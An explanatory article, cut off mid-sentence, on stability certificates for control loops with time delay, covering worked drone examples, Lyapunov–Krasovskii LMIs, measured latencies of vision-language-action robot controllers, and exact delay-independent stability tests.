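# Stability certificates for control loops with delay, and the verification of neural-network controllers

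## What is a delayed feedback loop, and what do the two kinds of certificate promise?

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to choose the machine's next action. Cruise control, autopilots and thermostats all work this way. By the time the action takes effect, the measurement is old. If it is old enough, the machine's state has changed so much that the correction pushes it the wrong way, and a loop that would have settled swings wider and wider instead.

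Fridman's (2014) *Tutorial on Lyapunov-based methods for time-delay systems* traces equations with delay back to Bernoulli and Euler, and their systematic study to the 1940s. That study led to the stability certificate, a mathematical proof that a particular loop settles despite its delay. Some certificates hold for a delay of any length, and others only for delays up to a stated number of seconds. Control theorists first built both kinds for linear loops. Engineers now also use neural networks as controllers, and it is much harder to get a certificate for a neural-network controller in a loop with delay.

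### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a drone should hover above a mark on the ground. A camera measures how far off the drone is, a radio link carries the measurement to a computer, the computer works out a command, and the motors carry it out. Each step takes time: the camera has to expose and read out a frame, the data wait in a queue and then travel over the link, the computer has to run its program, and the motors take a moment to change speed. Scholl and Gröll (2023), in *Stability Criteria for Time-Delay Systems from an Insightful Perspective*, list the same four sources of delay: measurement, network, data processing and actuator.

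Digital control adds a less obvious delay. The actuator holds the last command until a new one arrives, so the command ages between updates. *Using Delay for Control* (Fridman and Selivanov, 2025) describes a networked loop in which the age of the data behind the current command follows a sawtooth pattern, rising steadily and dropping at each update.

For now let the total be a constant τ, the time between a measurement and the moment when the action based on it takes effect. (How large τ is for real neural controllers is the next question.) Suppose the machine obeys x'(t) = A x(t) + B u(t), where x is a list of numbers describing its condition, x' is the rate of change and u is the command. If the controller multiplies the measured x by a fixed matrix K, the command in force at time t is K x(t−τ), and the loop becomes

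x'(t) = A0 x(t) + A1 x(t−τ),

with A0 = A and A1 = BK. The matrix A0 describes what the machine does by itself, and A1 what the late correction does to it.

The delay means that x(t) alone no longer determines the future, unlike in an ordinary differential equation. Suppose two drones are both 1 m from the mark at time zero, and each has a controller that commands a velocity proportional to the offset measured τ seconds earlier. One has been hovering at that spot for at least τ seconds, so it starts back at once. The other was hovering exactly above the mark until a gust knocked it to the same spot at time zero. Its controller is still using measurements of zero, so it stays put for τ seconds. Predicting either drone's motion requires its whole trajectory over the last τ seconds, which is called its history.

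*Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) treats the state of a system as the smallest memory needed to compute its future. In discrete time, a delay of ten steps needs ten stored samples, so the memory is still a finite list. In continuous time, the memory has to hold a function on an interval, and no finite list of numbers can specify an arbitrary function. The drone's loop is therefore infinite-dimensional, even though its position is a single number.

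The roots of the system show the same thing. For x' = Ax without delay, one tries a solution of the form e^(st)v, where v is a fixed vector, and finds that s must satisfy det(sI − A) = 0. That is a polynomial equation, and its n roots are the eigenvalues of A. If they all have negative real parts, A is a Hurwitz matrix and every solution decays to zero. With delay, the same trial gives

det(sI − A0 − e^(−sτ) A1) = 0.

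The exponential turns the polynomial into an equation that generally has infinitely many roots. As before, the loop is stable for a given τ exactly when every root has a negative real part. Mirkin shows that any bounded region of the complex plane contains finitely many roots and that, for loops of this form, the real parts of the distant roots tend to minus infinity. Those roots correspond to motions that die out very fast, so stability depends on a few roots near the imaginary axis.

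### One loop worked in full

Let the drone's offset be a single number x and let the velocity command be −k times the delayed measurement:

x'(t) = −k x(t−τ), with k > 0.

The characteristic equation is s + k e^(−sτ) = 0. At τ = 0 it has one root, s = −k, and the loop is stable. As τ grows, the rightmost roots move continuously, so the loop can lose stability only when a root reaches the imaginary axis. Put s = iω, then, and separate the real and imaginary parts:

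k cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωτ).

Complex roots come in mirror-image pairs, so we only need to check ω > 0 (ω = 0 would require k = 0). The first equation makes ωτ an odd multiple of π/2, where the sine is 1 or −1. Since ω is positive, the sine must be 1, so ω = k and kτ equals π/2 plus a non-negative multiple of 2π. When kτ is below π/2, no root has reached the imaginary axis, and the loop is stable.

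We still have to check that the roots cross the imaginary axis at kτ = π/2 and don't turn back. Differentiating the characteristic equation with respect to τ gives ds/dτ = −s²/(1 + sτ). At s = ik its real part, k²/(1 + k²τ²), is positive, so the pair crosses from left to right as τ increases. The same calculation applies at every later crossing, so roots enter the unstable half-plane but never leave it, and the loop is stable exactly when kτ < π/2.

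With k = 5 per second, the drone tolerates delays up to π/10, about 0.31 s. Doubling the gain k halves this limit. At the limit, the drone swings with a period of 2π/k, four times the delay. Each correction therefore arrives a quarter of a cycle late and is at full strength as the drone passes over the mark.

Delay changes how the drone behaves well before it destroys stability. According to Fridman and Selivanov, a drone pushed off its target returns without overshooting when kτ is below 1/e (a delay of about 0.07 s here). Between 1/e and π/2 it overshoots and oscillates but still settles. Above π/2 the oscillation grows, though in a real machine something eventually limits the growth. The University of Pittsburgh lecture notes *Delay equations in biology* apply the same analysis to a population that responds late to crowding. With a growth rate of 2, stability is lost at a delay of about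 0.78, and a simulation at 0.8 settles into a steady cycle of period 3.31, close to the predicted π.

### Proof by energy

The roots determine whether a linear loop with a known delay is stable. Other loops need a more exact definition of stability and another way to prove it. The target, taken as x = 0, is stable if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any history within δ of zero leads to a trajectory that stays within ε of zero forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories from small enough histories tend to zero, and exponentially stable if they do so at least as fast as some decaying exponential. For the linear loop with constant delay, asymptotic and exponential stability are equivalent. From here on, "stable" means at least asymptotically stable.

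The standard way to prove this without solving the equation is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V(x), something like energy, that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. For x' = Ax the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, meaning that xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x. This V decreases if AᵀP + PA is negative definite. This condition is linear in the unknown P, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which a computer can solve efficiently by convex optimisation.

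The simple version fails with delay because the energy can rise even when the loop is stable. For the drone, V = x² changes at the rate −2k x(t) x(t−τ), which is positive whenever the drone has just crossed the mark and the old measurement still has the opposite sign. There are two classical repairs. Nikolay Krasovskii computed the energy from the entire history, which gives a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional. Boris Razumikhin kept an energy that depends only on the present state, but required it to decrease only when past energies are not much larger than the present one.

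The simplest Krasovskii functional is xᵀPx plus the integral of x(s)ᵀS x(s) over the last τ seconds, where S is a second positive definite matrix. Its derivative is a quadratic expression in x(t) and x(t−τ), because the integral contributes only the values of its integrand at the two end points. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives the resulting condition, which does not depend on τ: the block matrix with first row A0ᵀP + PA0 + S and PA1, and second row A1ᵀP and −S, must be negative definite.

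For the one-state loop x'(t) = −3x(t) + 0.5x(t−τ), the values P = 1 and S = 3 prove stability for every constant delay. They give a block matrix with −3 in both diagonal entries and 0.5 in the other two, which is negative definite. These two values are the certificate, and anyone can check them by hand, without a simulation. For the drone, A0 is zero, so the upper left entry is S, which is positive, and no choice of P and S can make the matrix negative definite. The test has to fail here because the drone's loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.31 s.

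Now replace the fixed gain by a feedforward neural network. In operation the network is a fixed function u = Φ(y) from the measurement y to the command u. It passes y through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and usually applies a simple curve such as tanh to every entry. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, study loops of the form

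x'(t) = A0 x(t) + A1 x(t−τ) + B Φ(C x(t−τ)),

where C picks out the measured quantities and Φ(0) = 0, so that the machine can rest at its target. The characteristic equation no longer describes the whole loop. One can still replace Φ by its slope at the target and examine the roots of that linear loop, and Scholl and Gröll note that this principle generally survives delay. But it guarantees settling only from some neighbourhood of the target, of unknown size. A useful certificate for a network has to come with a region in which it holds.

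### What the engineer still has to guarantee

A delay-independent certificate proves that the loop is stable for every finite constant delay. A delay-dependent certificate proves that it is stable for all delays up to a stated bound, τ_max. That bound can't exceed the critical delay, which is the smallest constant delay at which a loop that is stable without delay stops being stable.

The words "all delays up to" matter because a loop that is stable at one delay can be unstable at a shorter one, so testing only the longest expected delay is not enough. Mirkin works through a lightly damped oscillator with delayed feedback that is stable for delays below about 0.25, unstable from there to 3.78, and stable again until 5.60. Testing this loop only at a delay of 4 would miss the instability at a delay of 1.

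A delay-dependent certificate guarantees stability only if the delay never exceeds τ_max, so somebody has to make sure that it doesn't, even when the link is congested, a packet is lost or the computer is busy with something else. Keeping the average delay below τ_max is not enough. A single late packet may not destabilise the machine, but the proof no longer applies if the delay exceeds τ_max.

A delay-independent certificate is attractive because it removes that duty. The engineer must still ensure that the model is accurate, because the proof applies only to the model's matrices, and that the delay is constant, unless the certificate explicitly covers varying delays. A loop that is stable for every delay can also settle slowly at some of them. The loop with −3 and 0.5 above decays at a rate of 2.5 per second without delay. At a delay of 10 s, its slowest root gives a rate of about 0.17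 per second, so it takes more than ten times as long to settle. Many loops can't have such a certificate, because a machine that needs its controller to keep it stable will become unstable if the delay is long enough. Exact tests for which linear loops qualify come later.

Either kind of certificate is usually only a sufficient condition, so a failed search for one does not show that the loop is unstable. For x'(t) = −x(t−τ(t)), with a delay that may vary arbitrarily fast, Fridman and Selivanov report that a simple LMI proves stability for delays up to 0.99, while the true limit is 1.5. For the drone with k = 5, these limits scale to just under 0.2 s and 0.3 s, so with a maximum delay of 0.25 s the LMI fails even though the loop is stable.

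### Stable is not the same as safe

A loop is stable if its state settles, and safe if the state never enters a forbidden region, such as the space behind a wall. A stable loop can still be unsafe, as the drone shows. Let k = 5 per second and τ = 0.25 s, so that kτ = 1.25 and the loop is stable, and let the drone start from a steady hover 1 m from the mark. For the first 0.25 s every command is based on an offset of 1 m, so the drone flies at 5 m/s and ends up 0.25 m past the mark. It keeps going, more and more slowly, until the measurement taken as it crossed the mark takes effect at 0.45 s. By then it is 0.75 m past the mark. With nothing in the way it would eventually settle, but it would hit a wall half a metre beyond the mark.

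The definition of stability does limit such excursions when the system starts close enough to equilibrium, but the allowed starting distance δ may be tiny. A system can also be safe without ever settling, as when a drone circles forever inside a permitted zone.

The literature on neural controllers does not always distinguish safety from stability. Montazeri and Siami use "safe" in their title and describe their method as safety certification, but their theorems establish local exponential stability.

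## How late do neural-network controllers act, and what does that do to them?

The drone with a gain of 5 per second tolerates 0.31 s of delay. Some neural controllers act well within that time, and others take several seconds. The slow ones are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's next movements.

### Where the time goes

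In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed to be mounted on a robot. With all optional speed-ups switched off, the median call took 77 ms for the fastest model and 6.3 s for the slowest. Call time depended mainly on how many passes a model must run in sequence to generate its actions; model size explained at most 15% of the variance. The slowest model writes its actions as 208 text tokens, which takes 99% of the call. Better compilation, a specialised runtime and lower numerical precision together made π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, 7.2 times as fast on the same machine.

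On a dedicated computer, slow calls take only a little longer than typical ones. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents a runtime for VLAs, reports a median of 457 ms and a 95th percentile of 468 ms for one small model on a small onboard computer. In *VLALagBench* (2026), Wen, Xu and colleagues ran π0.5 on a desktop graphics card (an RTX 4090) and measured a 99th percentile of 61 ms with the model's standard software and 33 ms with a faster runtime.

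Inference is only part of the delay τ. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the other parts on a physical robot that folds clothes with two arms. The robot's camera filmed a running clock on a screen while the arm made small periodic movements, and they used time stamps and phase shifts to work out the lag of each stage. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) similarly measured delays in a car steered remotely over commercial mobile networks in Luxembourg. They put gyroscopes on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, a light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen. The table groups both sets of measurements by stage.

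| Stage | Folding robot (Wu and colleagues) | Remote car, 5G (Provost and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 50 ms | about 120 ms |
| Computation | 62 ms (π0.5) | about 70 ms (video and commands) |
| Transmission | left out | about 25 ms |
| Operator's wheel and screen | none | about 13 ms |
| Actuation | 15 ms | about 270 ms |
| Sum | 127 ms | about 500 ms |

The folding robot's sum is a lower limit, because it leaves out queueing and the link between robot and computer. A faster network alone has a limited effect on the sum, because the other delays remain. Like many VLAs, π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over ten passes. Wu and colleagues cut the ten passes to two, which reduced inference from 62 to 22 ms, but the sum falls only from 127 to 88 ms. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that on another robot, whose model runs on an older graphics card,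 the same cut shortened the time from request to actions from 262 to 154 ms.

A person steered the car, but a neural network at the remote station would depend on the same camera, link and steering motor. The radio link accounts for about a twentieth of the total delay. The camera and actuation account for most of it, though Provost and colleagues inferred those two shares by subtraction. Remote driving systems usually aim for a delay of 100 to 150 ms, according to *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026). At 500 ms, the drone's gain would have to stay below about 3.1 per second.

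A delay-dependent certificate has to cover the longest delays, which are harder to establish on a mobile network. The car's median delay was 498 ms on 5G, and the middle half of the measurements spanned 56 ms, but the car was parked, so it never switched between radio cells. In earlier work on remote driving, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, found an average of 202 ms from camera to screen, with peaks above 300 ms. They estimated that their measurements were accurate only to about 50 ms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Network-Induced Delays on Autonomous Vehicle Steering Stability*, simulated a car steered by a remote computer. On a good network, its delay averages 0.28 s and peaks at 0.43 s. On a congested network that loses 82% of the packets, the average rises only to 0.37 s, but the peak reaches 0.73 s.

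When a robot arm is controlled from another computer, the delay depends mostly on the distance and the machine. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports 76 ms for inference, plus 10 to 20 ms for a local network. *vla.cpp* reports a round trip of 582 ms for an arm served by a small desktop computer, including about 161 ms for the network.

VLAs compensate for slow inference by producing several actions per call, known as an action chunk. The robot executes the first part of a chunk and then switches to a newer one, so τ varies even when every call takes equally long. If inference takes 100 ms and the robot executes five actions of 50 ms each from a chunk, the first takes effect 100 ms after the camera image and the fifth 300 ms after it. τ therefore follows the same sawtooth as the age of the data in a networked loop. However, the later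 actions are predictions of what will suit the situation when they are executed, which helps as long as the situation develops as predicted.

### Trained policies under added delay

Wen and colleagues tested existing policies (trained rules that turn observations into actions) in a simulator where they could set the inference time in steps of 50 ms, with 200 trials per condition. When the robot had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 71.5% of trials with no added delay and in 40.5% with two steps of delay (100 ms). Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target hardly moved, even four steps (200 ms) changed success by only a few percentage points.

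Part of the loss comes from old images. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. But the robot in these trials also stopped while it waited for each new chunk, and in some tasks the pauses did more harm than the old images. When π0.5 had to drop a package into a moving basket with a 200 ms delay, letting the arm keep moving during inference raised success from 48.5% to 81.5%, although the images were on average just as old. The same change raised another model's success rate, that of GR00T N1.7, only from 30% to 32%.

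Wen and colleagues also tested a real arm, with five attempts per condition. The arm grasped a small bag moving at 2 cm/s three times when the delay was 267 ms and never when it was 467 ms. It grasped stationary objects on every attempt.

That last observation probably explains why delay seems harmless in an experiment in *vla.cpp*. The experiment held back every chunk by up to 2 s before passing it to a two-armed robot, and the robot still succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every setting. The objects lay still and the arms held their position while they waited, so the robot lost little but time. A drone in wind or a robot balancing on two legs can't stop and wait like this.

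*vla.cpp* also reports a simulated test of how the age of observations within a chunk affects success. A policy that produced 50 actions per call succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when the robot took a new image after every 16 actions, but in 19 when the robot executed all 50 actions before taking another.

Black and colleagues designed real-time chunking to keep the arm moving without jerks. It computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. It fixes the actions that the robot will have executed by the time the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest so that they continue smoothly. They compared it with other methods in 480 trials, using π0.5 on six household and workshop tasks, and added 100 or 200 ms to the normal delay. Real-time chunking lost no throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time), while stopping to wait for the next chunk became steadily worse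 as the delay grew. A third method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

Of these results, the oscillation looks most like the drone's instability. The trained network was the same in all three cases, so the cause lay in how the software used its late output. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, found a related fault in a method for speeding up robot motion. When inference ran in the background, successes fell from 45 of 50 to 20 of 50, because the software miscounted how much of the plan the robot had already carried out. Correcting the count, with the speeds unchanged, raised successes to 47 of 50. A certificate for such a robot would have to cover this scheduling software as well as the network.

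### Why the latest observation is no longer enough

Engineers train many controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The standard methods assume the Markov property, which means that the present state and action contain everything that can be known about what happens next. With delay, the latest observation lacks some of this information. The two drones described earlier were at the same place but moved differently because their histories differed. Two drones with the same delayed measurement can also be in different places by now, depending on what their controllers commanded in the meantime, but a policy that receives only the measurement must give both the same command.

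The remedy is to add the missing commands to the input. For a delay of Δ time steps, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines the augmented state as

(s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), a(t−Δ+1), …, a(t−1)),

that is, the last observed state s followed by the Δ most recent actions a. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) credits the technique to work from 1992 and 2003. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), points out its practical appeal: ordinary learning algorithms then work with hardly any changes.

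The drone shows what the extra inputs do. Let time run in steps and let each action be a displacement, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t). Without delay, the best policy is a(t) = −x(t), which brings the drone to the mark in one step. Now let the measurements arrive two steps late, and start the drone from a steady hover 1 m from the mark. The same policy becomes a(t) = −x(t−2), and the positions are 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 and so on, in ever wider swings. But the present position is easy to work out:

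x(t) = x(t−2) + a(t−2) + a(t−1).

A policy that also receives the last two actions can add them to the old measurement to get the current position x(t), then command −x(t). In the first step it moves the drone by −1. In the second step the measurement is still 1, but the recorded action of −1 cancels it, so the drone stays on the mark.

This works perfectly only because nothing else moves the drone. A gust during the last two steps would appear in neither the old measurement nor the actions. The augmented state would then give only a probability distribution for the present position, and the policy could do no better than act on that. Augmenting the state restores the Markov property, but the delay still reduces performance. The number of possible inputs also grows quickly with the delay. With ten possible actions and a delay of five steps, each observed state has 100,000 possible action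 histories, which makes the controller harder to verify.

Random delays complicate control further because the policy must account for which actions the latest measurement already reflects. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) pairs the most recent usable state with all the actions taken since that state occurred, so the input changes length. Measurements can also arrive out of order. If the state from step 3 arrives before the state from step 2, the method keeps using the state from step 1 until the state from step 2 arrives. A simpler option is to hold every measurement until it is as old as the longest expected delay, which makes the delay constant but always as long as the worst case.

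### Training with randomised delays

Another approach is to train the policy with many different delays. The simulator draws a random delay for each episode or step and delivers the measurement that late, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to perform well on average over the draws.

The benefit of this is easy to calculate for the stepwise drone. Let the policy be a(t) = −k x(t−Δ), where only k is learned. If Δ is always 0, training should find k = 1. If Δ is 0, 1 or 2 in different episodes, every k above 0.618 makes the drone diverge in the episodes with two steps of delay, so training should push k below that. With k = 0.6 the drone settles at all three delays, but without delay it keeps 40% of its offset after the first step, whereas k = 1 would leave none. A policy that also receives time stamps and recent actions can avoid this compromise, since it can reconstruct the present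 position at each delay.

In the steering study, where conditions were more realistic, Li and colleagues report that designing for the varying delay instead of its average reduced the root-mean-square error of the car's sideways motion by more than 54%. They compared the two designs in simulation, using a linear control law with two gains, so the figure does not carry over to trained networks. It does suggest that training a network at the average delay would be a poor substitute for training it on the whole range.

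### Why passing such tests is not a certificate

If a policy trained on random delays succeeds in all of 200 test runs with new random delays, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. The delay experiment in *vla.cpp* had ten successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Both figures assume that delays in service follow the same distribution as in the test, but a congested network can change that distribution within minutes.

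A certificate, by contrast, covers every delay it allows and every starting history in a stated region, however improbable. Sampling can't cover them all. If the delay can take three values at each step, a run of 600 steps has about 10^286 possible delay sequences, and the harmful ones may be so regular that random draws almost never produce them. For example, the drone with k = 5 per second settles at every constant delay up to 0.31 s, so tests at these delays would find nothing wrong. But if the delay can vary arbitrarily, the limit is 0.3 s, and some sequences that never exceed 0.31 s prevent the drone from settling.

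Tests do catch things that a proof about a model leaves out, such as a sticking joint or the faulty bookkeeping that Chen found. One can also use a learned component without having to trust what it learned. Attarzadeh, Ghaemifar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators*, let a network adjust the controller of a remotely operated arm whose delays vary below known bounds. The network sets only the stiffness and damping gains on the remote side, and its choices must stay within fixed limits and satisfy

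4 B_l B_r ≥ (T_l + T_r)² K_l K_r + ε.

Here B_l and B_r are the damping gains at the operator's side and the remote side, K_l and K_r are the stiffness gains, T_l and T_r are the largest delays in the two directions, and ε is a small safety margin. If the delays double and the damping stays the same, the product of the stiffness gains has to fall to about a quarter of its previous value. The stability argument uses a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional and depends on these restrictions and the delay bounds, not on how well the network has learned.

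## When is a linear system stable for every delay?

An exact test using only the matrices A0 and A1 determines whether the linear loop x'(t) = A0 x(t) + A1 x(t−τ) is stable at every delay. For loops that fail the test, nearly the same calculation gives the critical delay.

### The exact test for one delay

Yanchuk, Wolfrum and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute stability and absolute hyperbolicity in systems with discrete time-delays*, prove that the loop is stable for every finite constant delay exactly when

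- A0 is Hurwitz,
- A0 + A1 is nonsingular, meaning that its determinant is not zero, and
- ρ((iωI − A0)⁻¹A1) < 1 for every real ω other than zero.

Here ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of a matrix.

The requirement on A0 comes from very long delays. If A0 has an eigenvalue λ with a positive real part, then near s = λ the factor e^(−sτ) shrinks towards zero as τ grows. The characteristic equation det(sI − A0 − e^(−sτ)A1) = 0 approaches det(sI − A0) = 0 there, so the loop acquires a root close to λ. In physical terms, the machine runs away before the correction arrives. (An eigenvalue exactly on the imaginary axis, like the drone's, takes a longer argument with the same result.)

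The sum A0 + A1 matters because e^(−sτ) equals 1 at s = 0 for every delay τ. If the determinant of A0 + A1 is zero, then s = 0 is a root for every τ, and the loop can stay indefinitely at states other than its target.

The spectral radius condition rules out self-sustaining oscillations. Suppose the delayed signal x(t−τ) oscillates at frequency ω. Since A0 is Hurwitz, the present state x(t) settles into an oscillation at the same frequency, and the matrix (iωI − A0)⁻¹A1 determines its size and phase. The delay then shifts this oscillation in time without changing its size. The oscillation sustains itself only if the shifted signal matches the original x(t−τ), which requires e^(iωτ) to be an eigenvalue of this matrix. Since e^(iωτ) has absolute value 1 for every τ, it cannot be an eigenvalue when the spectral radius is below 1, whatever the delay.

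The loop must also be stable at zero delay, and the same conditions guarantee this. The eigenvalues of A0 + zA1 start in the left half-plane at z = 0 and move continuously as z increases to 1. One could reach the imaginary axis at iω only if 1/z, which is at least 1, were an eigenvalue of (iωI − A0)⁻¹A1. For nonzero ω this is impossible because the spectral radius of that matrix is less than 1. At ω = 0 the spectral radius is at most 1, by continuity, so z would have to be 1, but that is impossible because A0 + A1 is nonsingular.

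Conversely, a loop that violates the radius condition is not stable at some delay. The radius tends to zero at high frequencies, so if it is 1 or more at some positive frequency, it equals 1 at that frequency or a higher one. Call this frequency ω. Some eigenvalue at ω has the form e^(iθ), and the delay θ/ω puts a root on the imaginary axis.

The loop with A0 = −3 and A1 = 0.5 easily passes the test because its radius is 0.5/√(9 + ω²), which never exceeds 1/6. The drone's loop fails the test because its A0 is zero.

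The radius condition is older than this formulation. Chen and Latchman (1995), in *Frequency sweeping tests for stability independent of delay*, gave tests of this kind, in which one computes a quantity frequency by frequency and checks that it stays below 1. The sweep can stop at a finite frequency. Li, Gao and Gu (2016), in *Delay-Independent Stability Analysis of Linear Time-Delay Systems Based on Frequency*, point out that the radius is automatically below 1 when ω exceeds the sum of the largest singular values of A0 and A1. (The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.)

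### Why zero frequency is special

The radius may equal 1 at ω = 0, as in Scholl and Gröll's example x'(t) = −x(t) − x(t−τ). Its radius is 1/√(1 + ω²), which is below 1 except at ω = 0. A signal at zero frequency could sustain itself only if the delay reversed its sign, but delay leaves a constant signal unchanged. The loop is therefore stable at every finite delay.

This stability is weak, though. At a delay of 10 s, the slowest root gives a decay rate of about 0.0036 per second, compared with 2 per second without delay. If the delayed coefficient is −1.001 instead of −1, the loop has a critical delay of about 69 s. Control theorists call a loop strongly delay-independently stable if the radius is below 1 at zero frequency as well. Practical designs should meet this stronger condition, because nobody knows the matrices of a real machine exactly.

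### Stable at all long delays

Yanchuk and colleagues also show that a loop is stable for every delay exactly when it is stable for all sufficiently long delays. This is because delaying an oscillation by an extra full period leaves it unchanged. If a loop has a root at iω when the delay is τ, it has the same root at delays of τ + 2π/ω, τ + 4π/ω and so on. A loop that reaches the edge of stability at any delay therefore reaches it again at arbitrarily long ones.

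The theorem does not specify how long a "sufficiently long" delay is, so it does not justify testing at only one long delay. It does show that Mirkin's lightly damped oscillator, which regains stability at some longer delays, can't remain stable as the delay keeps growing.

### Turning the delayed matrix through every phase

Scholl and Gröll rearrange the same equation so that no frequency appears in it. On the imaginary axis, e^(−sτ) is a complex number of absolute value 1, so we can write it as e^(iφ) with some phase φ. A root at iω then requires iω to be an eigenvalue of

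A0 + e^(iφ)A1.

The test is to compute the eigenvalues of A0 + e^{iθ}A1 for every phase θ. If they all have negative real parts at every phase, the loop is strongly stable for every delay. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part at some phase, the loop is not stable for every delay. If the largest real part over all phases is exactly zero, the loop is still stable for every delay if A0 + A1 is Hurwitz and the eigenvalues touch the imaginary axis only at the origin.

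Because A0 and A1 are real, the sweep only has to cover phases from 0 to π. It needs no matrix inverse, and Scholl and Gröll program it in three lines of code, with a step of 0.001. The resulting plot shows only the sampled phases, so a strict proof also has to cover the gaps between them. Li, Gao and Gu provide LMIs that each cover a whole interval of phases.

### The first crossing gives the critical delay

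If a loop is stable without delay but fails the test, then at some phase φ between 0 and π the matrix A0 + e^(iφ)A1 has an eigenvalue iω with ω ≠ 0. The loop has a root at iω for every delay τ that satisfies e^(−iωτ) = e^(iφ). The shortest such delay is −φ/ω if ω is negative and (2π − φ)/ω if ω is positive. The critical delay is the smallest of these values over every such pair of φ and ω, because the loop, like the drone's, stays stable until the first root reaches the imaginary axis.

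Finding the critical delay requires following every eigenvalue, not only the rightmost. Scholl and Gröll give a three-state example in which the crossings correspond to delays of 2π, π and 3π/4. The critical delay is 3π/4, about 2.36, but the other two eigenvalues already have positive real parts at the phase where that crossing occurs, so a plot of only the rightmost eigenvalue would miss it.

For a single state the calculation is short. Put s = iω into the characteristic equation of x'(t) = a x(t) + b x(t−τ) and separate the real and imaginary parts:

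a + b cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = −b sin(ωτ).

Squaring and adding gives ω² = b² − a², so a crossing at nonzero frequency requires |b| > |a|. Suppose b is below −|a|, which also makes a + b negative and the loop stable without delay. For positive ω the sine must be positive, so the smallest solution is ωτ = arccos(−a/b), and the critical delay is

τ = arccos(−a/b) / √(b² − a²).

With a = 0 and b = −k this is π/(2k), the drone's limit.

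The formula lets us map every loop of this form. Plot a horizontally and b vertically, and draw the two diagonals b = a and b = −a, which cut the plane into four wedges:

- In the top and right-hand wedges, a + b is positive. The characteristic equation then has a positive real root whatever the delay, so the loop is never stable.
- In the left-hand wedge, a is below −|b|. The undelayed damping outweighs the delayed term, whatever its sign, and the loop is stable for every delay.
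- In the bottom wedge, b is below −|a|, and the loop is stable up to the critical delay. Once it loses stability, no longer delay restores it.

On the diagonal b = −a, the loop is not asymptotically stable at any delay. The fragile loops, which are stable at every finite delay but not strongly stable, lie on the lower left border, where b = a and a is negative.

The drone sits on the vertical axis, in the middle of the bottom wedge. Moving left adds undelayed damping and lengthens the critical delay, which grows without limit near the border of the left-hand wedge. At a = −0.75 and b = −1, the critical delay is 3.66. Machines to the right of the axis are unstable without feedback. For example, at a = 1 and b = −1.05, the critical delay is 0.97.

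The same formula solves a two-state loop that researchers often use to compare delay-dependent LMIs:

x₁'(t) = −2x₁(t) − x₁(t−τ)

x₂'(t) = −0.9x₂(t) − x₁(t−τ) − x₂(t−τ).

The first equation does not contain x₂, and with a = −2 and b = −1 it lies in the left-hand wedge, so x₁ decays at every delay and affects x₂ only as a disturbance that dies out. The second equation has a = −0.9 and b = −1, so its critical delay is arccos(−0.9)/√(1 − 0.81) = 6.1726. The delay bound from any correct certificate for this loop must be below that value, and the gap shows how conservative the method is.

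### A certificate from energy

The energy method carries over more easily than these tests to loops with a neural network. Take the Krasovskii functional introduced earlier,

V = x(t)ᵀPx(t) + ∫ x(s)ᵀSx(s) ds,

with the integral running from t−τ to t. Differentiating the first term gives 2x(t)ᵀP(A0x(t) + A1x(t−τ)). The integral gains x(t)ᵀSx(t) at its front end and loses x(t−τ)ᵀSx(t−τ) at its back end. Together,

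dV/dt = x(t)ᵀ(A0ᵀP + PA0 + S)x(t) + 2x(t)ᵀPA1x(t−τ) − x(t−τ)ᵀSx(t−τ).

This is a quadratic form in the pair x(t), x(t−τ). It is negative for every nonzero pair exactly when its block matrix is negative definite, which is the LMI quoted earlier. The delay does not appear in the LMI because the condition covers every pair of vectors, without using the fact that x(t−τ) is an earlier value of x(t).

For one state, this loses almost nothing. Set P = 1 and S = q. The matrix has entries 2a + q and −q on the diagonal and b in the other two places, and it is negative definite when q is positive and

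q² + 2aq + b² < 0.

The left side is smallest at q = −a, where it equals b² − a². So a solution exists exactly when a is negative and |b| < |a|, which is the left-hand wedge without its border. Choosing S = −a always works there, which is why the certificate for the loop with a = −3 and b = 0.5 uses S = 3.

With several states, the LMI can fail although the loop is stable for every delay. Humpherys (2026), in *Riccati Stability Without Auxiliary Matrices*, explains the failure by translating the LMI into frequencies. It has a solution exactly when A0 is Hurwitz and some positive definite matrix Q satisfies

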